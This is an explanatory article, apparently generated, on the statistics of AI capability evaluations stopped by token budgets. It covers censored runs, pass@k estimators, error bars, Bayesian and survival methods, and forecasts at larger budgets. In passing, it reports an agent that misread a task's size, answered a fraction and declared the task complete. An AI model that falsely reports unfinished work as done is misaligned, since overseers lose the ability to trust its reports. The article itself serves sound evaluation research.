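# Statistics for capability evaluations cut off by a fixed budget

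## What is lost when an evaluation stops at a fixed budget?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and counts how many it completes. The system is now often an agent, a language model inside a software loop that lets it run commands, read the results and act again. Agents can keep working for hours, so evaluators limit the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), turns, hours or dollars that each attempt can use. This limit is called the budget or the cap.

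Budget caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but evaluators who set them assume that a larger budget would barely change the result. That assumption was fair for older models, which mostly stalled early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that it began to fail in cyber security tests around November 2025. When it does not hold, a system may fail a task only because the attempt ended too soon, and its score at one budget does not show how it would perform with a larger one.

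### How a run ends

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from 55 fields, describes the stages of a run. The harness, the software around the model, prepares a virtual machine with the input files and programs for the task. It then sends the model the task description and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command or a mouse click, or submits its work. After a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation, condenses older parts if it gets too long, and calls the model again. When this loop ends, a scoring program compares the output files with a reference that the model could not see.

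A run can end in four ways: the model delivers a correct result, it delivers a wrong one, it gives up before producing what the task requires, or the harness stops the run at the cap while the model is still working. Excluding timeouts, Sun and colleagues counted 17% of the classifiable failures of one agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.7) as giving up.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three responses by one model to the same question, which asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made a division error and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes, and had reached 43, when it was cut off at 4,096 tokens. An evaluator who records only pass or fail would mark the last two as failures, losing the information that one gave a wrong final answer while the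 other was stopped before it gave any.

Evaluations differ in how they score runs cut off by the budget. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of agents that search the medical literature, gives no credit to a run without a submitted answer. Sun and colleagues score whatever files the agent has left behind. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) replaces missing answers with uninformative ones, such as a randomly drawn label. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) leaves unfinished runs out of the average score and reports the completion rate beside it.

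### The success curve

A single score does not show when the runs succeeded. The success curve, F(t), does, because it gives the probability that a run has succeeded by the time it has spent t tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates F(t) from the token count at which each run first succeeds. The estimate is the number of runs that have succeeded at or below t, divided by the total number of runs, including those that never succeed.

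Suppose an evaluator runs one task 20 times, with a cap of 10 million (10M) tokens per run. Six runs succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9M tokens. Four end with a wrong final answer, after 2, 4, 6 and 7M. The harness stops the other ten at 10M, while they are still going. No run gives up, but one that did would count with the wrong answers because it could no longer succeed.

| Tokens spent | Succeeded | Ended wrong | Still running | Estimate of F(t) |
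|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1 | 0 | 19 | 5% |
| 2M | 2 | 1 | 17 | 10% |
| 3M | 3 | 1 | 16 | 15% |
| 4M | 3 | 2 | 15 | 15% |
| 5M | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20% |
| 6M | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| 7M | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20% |
| 8M | 5 | 4 | 11 | 25% |
| 9M | 6 | 4 | 10 | 30% |
| 10M | 6 | 4 | 10 | 30% |

An evaluator might want any of three quantities from these runs. The first is success within the tested budget, F(10M), which the runs directly estimate at 30%. The second is success at a stated larger budget, such as F(20M), which depends on what the ten unfinished runs would have done between 10M and 20M. The third is the plateau, the level at which the curve stops rising however large the budget, which depends on how those ten runs would have ended without a cutoff. For these 20 runs, both F(20M) and the plateau could be as low as 30%, if none of the ten would have succeeded, or as high as 80%, if all of them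 would have. Published scores estimate success within the tested budget, but readers who take one as a measure of what a model "can do" are treating it as the plateau.

Even inside the tested range, the curve depends on whether each budget gets its own runs. Reading F(5M) off runs with a 10M cap assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a 5M cap. That is doubtful if the model knows its budget, as in the tests by Sonthalia and colleagues, whose agents could look up their remaining time and tokens at any point. Starting fresh runs at every budget avoids this assumption but adds chance differences between runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) used fresh runs and found that results on single tasks flipped between right and wrong from one budget to the next, and that average accuracy sometimes fell as the budget grew.

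Measured success rates also depend on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a run and give credit if any of them is correct, so their curves cannot fall and a wrong answer does not end the run. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks.

Evaluations also count tokens differently. The software that Gumus used counts the whole conversation again at every turn, whereas Sonthalia and colleagues count each output token as two tokens and each cached input token as a tenth of one. A budget of 10M tokens can therefore allow much more work in one evaluation than in another.

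### Censored is not truncated

Statisticians call the ten unfinished runs right-censored. The evaluator knows that any success in them would come after the 10M limit, but not how far after. Jiang and colleagues record two things for each response: its length or the cap, whichever is smaller, and whether it was correct, incorrect or censored. They call the censoring administrative because it follows from a limit fixed in advance. This makes the analysis easier. If a supervisor had instead stopped the runs that looked hopeless, the unfinished runs would be worse than average, and standard methods for censored data would give success rates that are too high.

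The four runs with wrong answers had already finished, so a larger cap would not have changed them and they are not censored. Statisticians call such an ending a competing outcome because it rules out the event under study.

AI researchers often call a cut-off output "truncated". In statistics, the word describes data that lack some cases entirely, usually with no record of how many. If the evaluator in the example deleted every log that reached the cap and published the rest, a reader would see six successes in ten runs and wouldn't know about the other ten. Censored data include the ten capped runs and record that each went 10M tokens without a success.

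Dropping unfinished runs is misleading even when everyone knows how many there were. Jiang and colleagues point out that accuracy among finished responses is measured on a group that changes with the budget. In the example, four of the six runs that had finished by 5M tokens were successes (67%), compared with six of the ten that had finished by 10M (60%). Yet the success rate among all runs rose from 20% to 30%. An evaluator who looked only at finished runs would conclude that the extra 5M tokens had made the model worse.

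### How often caps matter

The share of runs that reach a cap varies widely. Sun and colleagues allowed five hours per run, and 3.8% of their runs reached that limit, with rates from 0.3% to 5.7% among the harnesses that had any timeouts. If all of those runs had gone on to pass, the overall pass rate would have risen by at most 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest tier, 6.4% of runs hit the cap while the average full-pass rate was below 1%, so unfinished runs far outnumbered successes. The unfinished runs on that tier had a mean score of only 1.3 out of 100 when they stopped, compared with 7.0 for the tier's other runs.

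Wiedmann and colleagues had agents find and operate specialist scientific models under time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and 19.3% of runs timed out. The rate was about 5% on a set of astronomy questions and 38% on an RNA-folding task. In 42% of configurations, some of the five repeated runs finished and others did not.

Task difficulty can greatly change the share of runs that reach the cap, even when everything else is held fixed. Gumus ran four agents with a cap of 40 messages. When the agents could find the published review that answered the question, 11 of 780 runs reached the cap. When he hid the review, so that they had to piece the answer together from older studies, 43 of 160 did.

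These rates measure how many outcomes are unknown, but only larger budgets can show how many of those runs would have succeeded. The best-known evidence that some would have comes from AISI's private cyber tasks. AISI and the security firm Irregular raised the cap to 50M tokens per run and found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10M to 50M. An evaluator who had stopped at 10M would have listed those tasks as beyond the models. The runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

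AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs to complete a task rises with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first and lowers estimates of the longest task a model can do. No model finished one simulated attack on a computer network, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, until the budget reached at least 30M tokens.

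The 8% is a share of tasks, not of runs, and AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. A model that solves a task once in fifty runs at 10M tokens may well fail in all of a handful of attempts, then succeed at 30M partly by luck. Models could therefore have solved some of the 8% with more runs at the smaller budget.

Sometimes a larger cap revealed almost nothing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, describes a model that regularly reached its token limit on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. A substantially larger budget gave it a negligible gain, and the testers suspected that it was spending its tokens unproductively. McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves for some benchmarks had flattened well before the cap, while others were still rising when they reached it.

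### A longer run or another attempt

An evaluator with a larger budget can extend each run or start additional runs. An experiment by Gumus shows why the two are easy to confuse. He took the tasks on which agents had reached the 40-message cap and reran three of the agents, which had accounted for 42 cut-off runs, with a cap of 80. On the second try, 20 of the 42 finished after more than 40 messages and 7 reached the new cap. The other 15 finished within the original 40 messages, so a new run was enough for them without the higher cap.

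Mean scores on these tasks (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.295 and 0.286 for two of the agents. The third agent's mean rose by 0.072, which chance could explain. Gumus had picked these tasks because they went badly the first time, so part of the gain would probably have appeared even if the cap had stayed the same. A sampling setting also differed between the two rounds. Still, at 80 messages one of the re-run agents matched the agent that had led at 40, and Gumus declined to report the 40-message ranking as a property of the models.

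The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If the true chance of success in the 20-run example is 30% per run, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, using at most 20M tokens in total. This calculation needs only results from within the tested budget. A single run of up to 20M tokens would use no more tokens, but the data show only that its chance of success is between 30% and 80%. Neither figure can substitute for the other, because two short runs help when success depends on a lucky start, while a long run helps when the task takes more than 10M tokens. Pass@k also assumes that the agent's user can tell which attempt is correct.

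This leads to two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from having few runs or few tasks. With 6 successes in 20 runs, the standard error of the 30% estimate is about 10 percentage points; with 600 successes in 2,000 runs, it would be about one. Extrapolation error is the error in predicting results at an untested budget, and more runs at the old cap may not reduce it. If the proportions stayed the same, 1,000 of the 2,000 runs would be unfinished, and F(20M) could still be anywhere from roughly 30% to 80%. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to let some runs continue past 10M tokens or make assumptions about how they would have gone.

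## How precisely is success within the tested budget known?

An evaluator who is estimating success only within the tested budget does not have to guess how unfinished runs would have continued. In the 20-run example, the ten capped runs count as non-successes, and the only statistical error in the 30% estimate is sampling error.

### Intervals for a single task

The usual model for such counts is the binomial. It assumes that every run has the same chance p of succeeding within the cap and that no run affects another. The probability of c successes in n runs is then C(n,c) pᶜ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ, where C(n,c) is the number of ways to choose c runs from n.

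The Clopper–Pearson interval follows from this formula. For 6 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit is 11.9%, the value of p at which 6 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 54.3%, the value at which 6 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the interval exact because it contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, whatever that rate is. With 600 successes in 2,000 runs, it would narrow to about 28% to 32%.

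Many evaluators use a normal approximation instead. They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 6 successes in 20 runs this gives 9.9% to 50.1%, which is close to the exact interval. The approximation is much worse when successes are rare, because its width depends on the observed rate. For one success in 20 it gives −4.6% to 14.6%, while the exact interval is 0.1% to 24.9%. If all 20 runs succeed, or all fail, the approximate interval has zero width.

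Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation in large samples. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations at each rate, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 data points, the intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

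They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected approximation that gives 14.5% to 51.9% for 6 successes in 20. In the simulations, both contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whereas Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. But the Wilson interval achieves 95% coverage only on average and can fall below it at particular true rates, so an evaluator who has to show that a success rate lies under a safety threshold may still prefer the exact Clopper–Pearson interval.

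The same method gives an interval at any budget up to the cap. At 5M tokens, 4 of the 20 runs had succeeded, for an exact interval of 6% to 44%. Another 2 of the 20 succeeded between 5M and 10M, so the interval for the increase in the success rate is 1% to 32%. The intervals at 5M and 10M (12% to 54%) overlap heavily, but because both come from the same runs, the overlap does not show that the extra tokens made no difference.

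### Estimating pass@k

Suppose that c of n runs of a task succeeded, and an evaluator wants to know the task's pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by counting. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs. A pick contains no success only if all k runs come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n−c,k) picks like that. The share of picks with at least one success is the estimate:

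pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

This estimator is unbiased: its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true pass@k. Any k runs chosen without looking at their results are k independent attempts, and they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over every possible choice of k runs keeps the same expected value and uses all n runs.

Putting the observed rate into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives a lower figure than the estimator. When n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, half of the 252 ways to pick five runs miss the one success, so the estimator gives 0.50. The formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. Chen and colleagues explain that using the formula this way amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same failure can come up several times in one set of five.

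On average, the shortcut underestimates pass@k. A task with a true success rate of 10% has a pass@5 of 0.41, which the shortcut matches when exactly one of ten runs succeeds. But ten runs produce no successes about 35% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. Averaged over all possible counts, the shortcut gives 0.35, while the counting estimator gives the correct 0.41. This happens because pass@k rises steeply at small values of p and then levels off, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a model can appear to improve just because someone ran it more often. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

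An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When k equals n, for example, the estimator gives 1 if any run of the task succeeded and 0 if none did. For a single task, an evaluator can get an interval for pass@k by converting both ends of the interval for p. With 6 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass@2 is 52% and the exact interval is 22% to 79%.

The estimator exists only for k up to n, because a set of 10 runs has no subset of 11. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats larger k as a forecasting problem, which needs a model of how difficulty varies among tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that changing the cap also changes the success probability being measured.

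### Variation between tasks and between runs

Tasks in a benchmark often differ greatly in difficulty. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. One of their agents had an average success rate of 34.4% per attempt and a pass@5 of 52.9%. If every task had offered the same 34.4% chance, pass@5 would have been 88%. The agent also solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with the 0.5% expected if the chances were equal. It had almost no chance of solving many of the tasks and was almost certain to solve others. Evaluators therefore need to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because calculating it from the benchmark's average success rate gives an answer that is too high.

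Differences between tasks also affect the error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. With K runs on each of M tasks, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / M

where B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. In his example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table applies these values to four designs and gives the standard error of the score in percentage points.

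| Design | For these tasks only | For the larger pool of tasks | If every run counted as a separate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Extra runs reduce only the W part. With 100 tasks, the standard error for the larger pool cannot fall below 2.9 points however many runs the evaluator adds.

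The last column shows the effect of treating runs of one task as independent tasks. With 20 runs on each of 100 tasks, the error bar is less than half as wide as it should be, because a second run of a task repeats much of the information in the first. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated answers. In the table's example ρ is 1/3, so the design effect is 7.3, and the 2,000 runs give about as precise an estimate as 270 tasks run once each. Miller recommends averaging the runs within each task, then computing the standard error from the M task averages.

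Whether B belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the listed tasks, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider set of tasks like them. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator needs only benchmark accuracy to report that an agent can break into one particular network, but needs generalized accuracy to describe its hacking ability in general.

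Repeating the whole benchmark and looking at the spread of scores captures only variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model always gives the same answers, repeated runs show no spread. But a different sample of 100 questions would typically change either score by about 5 points, so the 2-point lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

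Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest of ten single-run scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they estimated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per task, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those numbers match what a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points would require, so they apply to differences on these 500 tasks and leave out the error from the choice of tasks.

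Comparing two models, or two budgets, on the same tasks removes part of the variation between tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores. Chen and colleagues' programming benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems. Wang calculates that at about 50% accuracy, two models tested separately with one run per problem must differ by 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Taking the difference on each problem and averaging over many runs reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

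Tasks can come in groups, such as several exploits against the same server. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction he used is reliable only with many groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which the corrected standard errors tend to be too small. Bowyer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the correction fails in small samples.

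### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before any runs, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, c successes in n runs give an updated distribution with mean (c + 1)/(n + 2). For 6 successes in 20 runs, the mean is 31.8% and the 95% credible interval is 14.6% to 52.2%. Given the prior and the binomial model, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, a claim that a confidence interval does not support.

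*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach as a replacement for pass@k. Its method, Bayes@N, applies a uniform prior to each task separately, averages the estimates, and gives an exact formula for the uncertainty, even with only a few runs. It also allows more than two outcomes, so an evaluator could record a capped run separately from a wrong answer.

Bayes@N was tested by ranking 11 models on sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 runs per problem, and counting the runs needed before the ranking matched the final one and stayed that way. On problems from the HMMT and BrUMO contests, Bayes@N needed 44.2 and 27.1 runs on average, compared with 69.5 and 48.5 for the best version of pass@k. On a third set, AIME 2025, the ranking did not settle reliably within 80 runs. In a simulation with 30 problems and two models with true success rates of 60.8%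 and 62.1%, 80 runs per problem put the models in the right order 84% of the time, and 95% confidence required about 199 runs per problem.

Bayes@N converges to the final ranking faster than pass@k because it measures single-attempt success. The final ranking ordered the models by average accuracy over all 80 runs, which is what Bayes@N estimates. Pass@8 measures success in at least one of eight attempts and may rank the models differently even with unlimited data. Hariri and colleagues also prove that, with a uniform prior, Bayes@N always ranks models as plain average accuracy does, so the Bayesian part contributes the uncertainty estimate rather than the faster convergence.

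That estimate treats the tasks as fixed, so it leaves out B. Its prior also pulls each task's estimated success rate toward 50%, which matters most when tasks are hard and runs are few. For example, if a model succeeds in one of ten runs on each of 100 tasks, the observed rate is 10%, but Bayes@N gives 16.7% with a standard deviation of only 1 point. Averaging over many tasks reduces the standard deviation but not the bias from the prior. This bias doesn't change rankings when all models have the same number of runs, but it inflates estimates of rare dangerous capabilities.

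Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model that avoids both problems. It assumes that the tasks' success rates vary around a common average, and it estimates the average and the amount of variation from the data. In their simulations with grouped questions, it was the only method tested whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because they generated the data from the same model and priors. When they varied the priors used to generate the data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. NIST similarly uses mixed models, which estimate each task's difficulty along with each language model's ability. When NIST applied them to 22 language models, they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. They require more assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, some of which evaluators can check against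 the data.

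## What can survival analysis recover from runs that were cut off?

Binomial intervals and pass@k count a run that was cut off as a non-success and ignore when the other runs ended. Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, uses that information. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a trial, or the trial ends, before the event has happened. In an AI evaluation, the number of tokens a run has used replaces time.

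The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by the time a run has used t tokens. If any ending counts as the event, S(10M) in the 20-run example is 50%, because ten runs were still going when the harness stopped them. The hazard, h(t), is the chance of the event in the next small increment of tokens, given that it has not happened yet. Twelve runs were still going just before 8M tokens and one of them succeeded there, so the estimated hazard of success at 8M is 1 in 12. The hazard determines the survival function through S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the hazard from 0 to t.

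### Kaplan–Meier and wrong answers

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which dates from 1958, builds S(t) from the data without assuming any shape for the hazard. At each token count where the event happens, it takes the number of events, d, and the number of runs still under observation, n. It then multiplies the shares that got through:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

A censored run counts toward n until observation stops and then drops out. The method therefore assumes that the run would have had the same prospects as the runs that remained.

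An evaluator who wants a success rate might take success as the event and treat all other runs as censored, mistakenly including the four that ended with wrong answers. The table compares the result with the correct calculation, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Tokens | Runs still going just before | Successes | Kaplan–Meier success rate, 1 − S(t) | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
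| 1M | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2M | 19 | 1 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 3M | 17 | 1 | 15.3% | 15% |
| 5M | 15 | 1 | 20.9% | 20% |
| 8M | 12 | 1 | 27.5% | 25% |
| 9M | 11 | 1 | 34.1% | 30% |

For the same 20 runs, the success rate is 60% if we drop the cut-off runs, 30% if we count successes by 10M as a share of all runs, and 34% if we use Kaplan–Meier. The Kaplan–Meier figure is too high because it treats a run that answered wrongly at 2M as if it had left the experiment and might still have succeeded later, although a wrong answer ends the run.

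The 34% would describe a hypothetical evaluation with no wrong answers, and only if the time to a success and the time to a wrong answer were independent. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) notes that this independence is rare, which is why most methods for competing outcomes don't assume it. For instance, a model struggling with a problem may be both slow to succeed and quick to guess.

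The remedy is the cumulative incidence function, which *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026), a study of competing-risks models, defines as the probability that an event of a given type has happened by time t. For success, each step adds the share of runs still going multiplied by the hazard of success at that point. At 8M tokens, 12 of the 20 runs were still going (60%) and one of those 12 succeeded, which adds 60% × 1/12, or 5 percentage points. A wrong answer lowers the share still going, so the estimate gives that run no chance of a later success.

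### When the method adds something

Every success in the last column of the table adds 5 percentage points, or one run in 20. This always happens when all runs have the same cap, because the cumulative incidence at any budget up to the cap is then the number of successes so far divided by the number of runs. McFadyen and colleagues used one cap per benchmark, from 5M tokens for a set of expert-knowledge questions to 100M for a simulated network attack, so survival methods would reproduce their success curves exactly.

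The Kaplan–Meier curve is also a plain proportion in a much larger data set, from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested whether agents keep to a plan by offering them a small reward now or a larger one after 20 steps. The event was taking the small reward, and none of the 84,540 runs was censored before step 20. The hazard still helps to describe the timing. About 17% of agents gave in, and 6.2% did so at the very start, so the risk was far higher at the first step than at a typical later one. To compare conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a regression in which the log-odds of giving in at each step depend on the step, the model and the experimental setting.

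The estimate differs from the plain proportion when runs have different caps, for example when an evaluator adds new runs with a larger budget to older ones. Suppose that a second batch of 20 runs had a cap of 5M tokens and matched the first batch up to that point, with 4 successes, 2 wrong answers and 14 unfinished runs. Ten of the 40 runs succeeded, but 25% understates success at 10M because 14 runs were stopped at 5M. The cumulative incidence function uses all 40 runs up to 5M, by which point 20% have succeeded and 70% are still going. After that, it uses the 14 first-batch runs that continued. Two of them succeeded, which adds 70% × 2/14, or 10 points. The estimate is 30% again, but its standard error falls from 10.2 to 8.6 points because the extra runs make the first half of the curve more precise.

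The estimate can't extend past the largest cap, even when runs have different caps. After 10M tokens, no run is under observation, so n is zero. Drawing the curve as a flat line beyond that point requires an assumption about the unfinished runs.

### When a cutoff carries information

Runs with different caps can be safely combined only if the cutoff is unrelated to how the run would have gone. More precisely, the stopping point for a given task must be independent of when the outcome would have become known (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*). A fixed limit on steps or compute meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates it.

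The error from such a monitor can be large. In the first batch, 14 runs were still going at 5M tokens. Two of them later succeeded, two answered wrongly and ten never finished. If a monitor had correctly identified seven of those ten at 5M and stopped them, the standard calculation would assume that they would have succeeded as often as the seven runs left going. It would add 70% × 2/7, or 20 points, to the 20% that had already succeeded, giving 40% instead of 30%.

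A harness can contain a monitor of this kind even if nobody calls it one. To prevent unproductive loops, McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent. A run that keeps repeating a wrong answer is probably less likely to succeed than one that is trying new ideas. Their curves keep the stopped runs in the denominator as non-successes, which is correct for a test that includes the stopping rule. An analyst who reused the logs and marked those runs as censored would overestimate success.

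Pooling tasks can bias the estimate even when the cutoff is uninformative within each task. An evaluator may sensibly give hard tasks larger caps. The runs that continue past the smaller cap then all come from hard tasks, and a pooled estimate would apply their low success rate to the easy tasks too. Estimating a curve for each task and averaging the curves avoids this bias, but only up to the smallest cap.

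### One long run or several short ones

In a note on capability metrics, the evaluation organisation METR states that a curve read off long runs matches the results of separate runs at each budget when each step of a run depends on the past and not on expectations about the future. METR suggests that agents should ideally know their budget, but says the size of the effect is unclear.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured it for coding agents. Their main comparison ran a 30-billion-parameter open model on 136 small program repairs, with four runs per repair in each condition and a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. To separate the meaning of a budget announcement from the effect of adding any sentence to the prompt, they gave one group of agents a placebo sentence of similar length that said only that the task was part of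 a batch of evaluations.

| Condition | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| No cap except a hidden limit of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% |
| Cap enforced, agent not told | 53.5% |
| Cap enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered performance by 20 points. Under the cap, performance was 4.4 points higher with an announcement of the budget and 7.2 points higher with the placebo, a difference of −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). A per-turn countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than an irrelevant line in the same place. Knowing the budget therefore hardly mattered for these agents, and success curves from uninformed runs should be close to those from informed ones. However, the tasks were short and the models small, so an agent had little to plan. The harness also blocked new attempts unless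 the remaining budget covered the expected input plus 512 tokens of output. A long run might therefore record a success at 1,500 tokens on an attempt that a run capped at 1,532 would not have been allowed to start.

Web-search agents behaved differently in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The agents could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. On a set of hard research questions, one model answered 12.6% correctly without budget information and 14.6% when it saw its remaining calls after every step. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the figures were 10.3% and 12.8%. As the budget grew, accuracy levelled off for the agent without budget information but kept rising for the agent that had it.

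The uninformed agent averaged only about 14 searches per question under the limit of 100. Its curve flattened because it settled for an answer or decided it was stuck, and a larger cap would not have changed that. In survival terms, stopping early is a competing outcome, and the budget display lowered its hazard. Liu and colleagues had no placebo condition, and their display came with advice on how to spend at each budget level, so the gain may not come from the numbers alone.

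An agent can also fail to use the budget available to it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more of their budget they would need. Agents that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at the predictions (the correlation was about 0.35). Sonthalia and colleagues tested agents that could look up how much of their budget was left, and the 5M-token cap stopped 21 of 60 runs. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs and allowed overruns, the number of runs that fell short of the underlying model's own performance changed only from 48 to 47. One agent in the original tests misread a workload of millions of items as 49 items, answered those, and declared the task complete with about 4.95M tokens unused.

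An evaluator can check for such effects by doing a few new runs with a smaller cap and comparing the results with the curve from the long runs. The joint testing exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* made a similar comparison, plotting simulated success at a range of budgets beside results from actual experiments capped at 2.5M and 5M tokens.

### From 10M to 50M tokens

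Suppose the evaluator of the 20 runs wants the success rate with a budget of 50M tokens. Without any assumption about the unfinished runs, the answer lies between 30% and 80%, just as it did for 20M. The width of this range always equals the share of runs still going at the cap. Statisticians call the range that would remain even with unlimited runs at the old cap an identified set. With only 20 runs, sampling error widens the range. The exact lower limit for 6 successes in 20 is 12%, and the exact upper limit for 16 in 20 is 94%.

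The range tends to be widest where evaluators most want an answer. Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 2,787 competition mathematics questions from each of ten model configurations. The weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several stronger models mostly failed by running out of tokens. The best model was an exception, with short responses that rarely reached the cap.

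A single number requires an assumption about the hazards after 10M. The simplest is that they are constant. The 20 runs spent 147M tokens in total: 28M in the successful runs, 19M in those with wrong answers and 100M in the unfinished ones. Six successes in 147M tokens give a success hazard of 0.041 per million tokens, and four wrong answers give an error hazard of 0.027. Together they make 0.068, of which successes are 60%. Half of the runs were unfinished at 10M, so the forecast is

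F(50M) = 30% + 50% × 60% × (1 − e^(−0.068 × 40)) = 58%

The last factor is 0.93, so nearly all of the unfinished runs would end by 50M. An evaluator who ignored wrong answers and used only the success hazard would get 1 − e^(−0.041 × 50), or 87%. That is too high, because the success rate would be only 80% even if every unfinished run succeeded.

At the other extreme, the evaluator can assume that no run succeeds after 10M, which gives 30%. Raghu and colleagues make this assumption when they score agents' predictions of their own success. They set a cut-off run's chance of eventually succeeding to zero if nobody has estimated it, and call the result a pessimistic approximation. Cure models fall between the two extremes because they let some fraction of runs never succeed, and they belong with the tests for a plateau.

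### What a Weibull model changes

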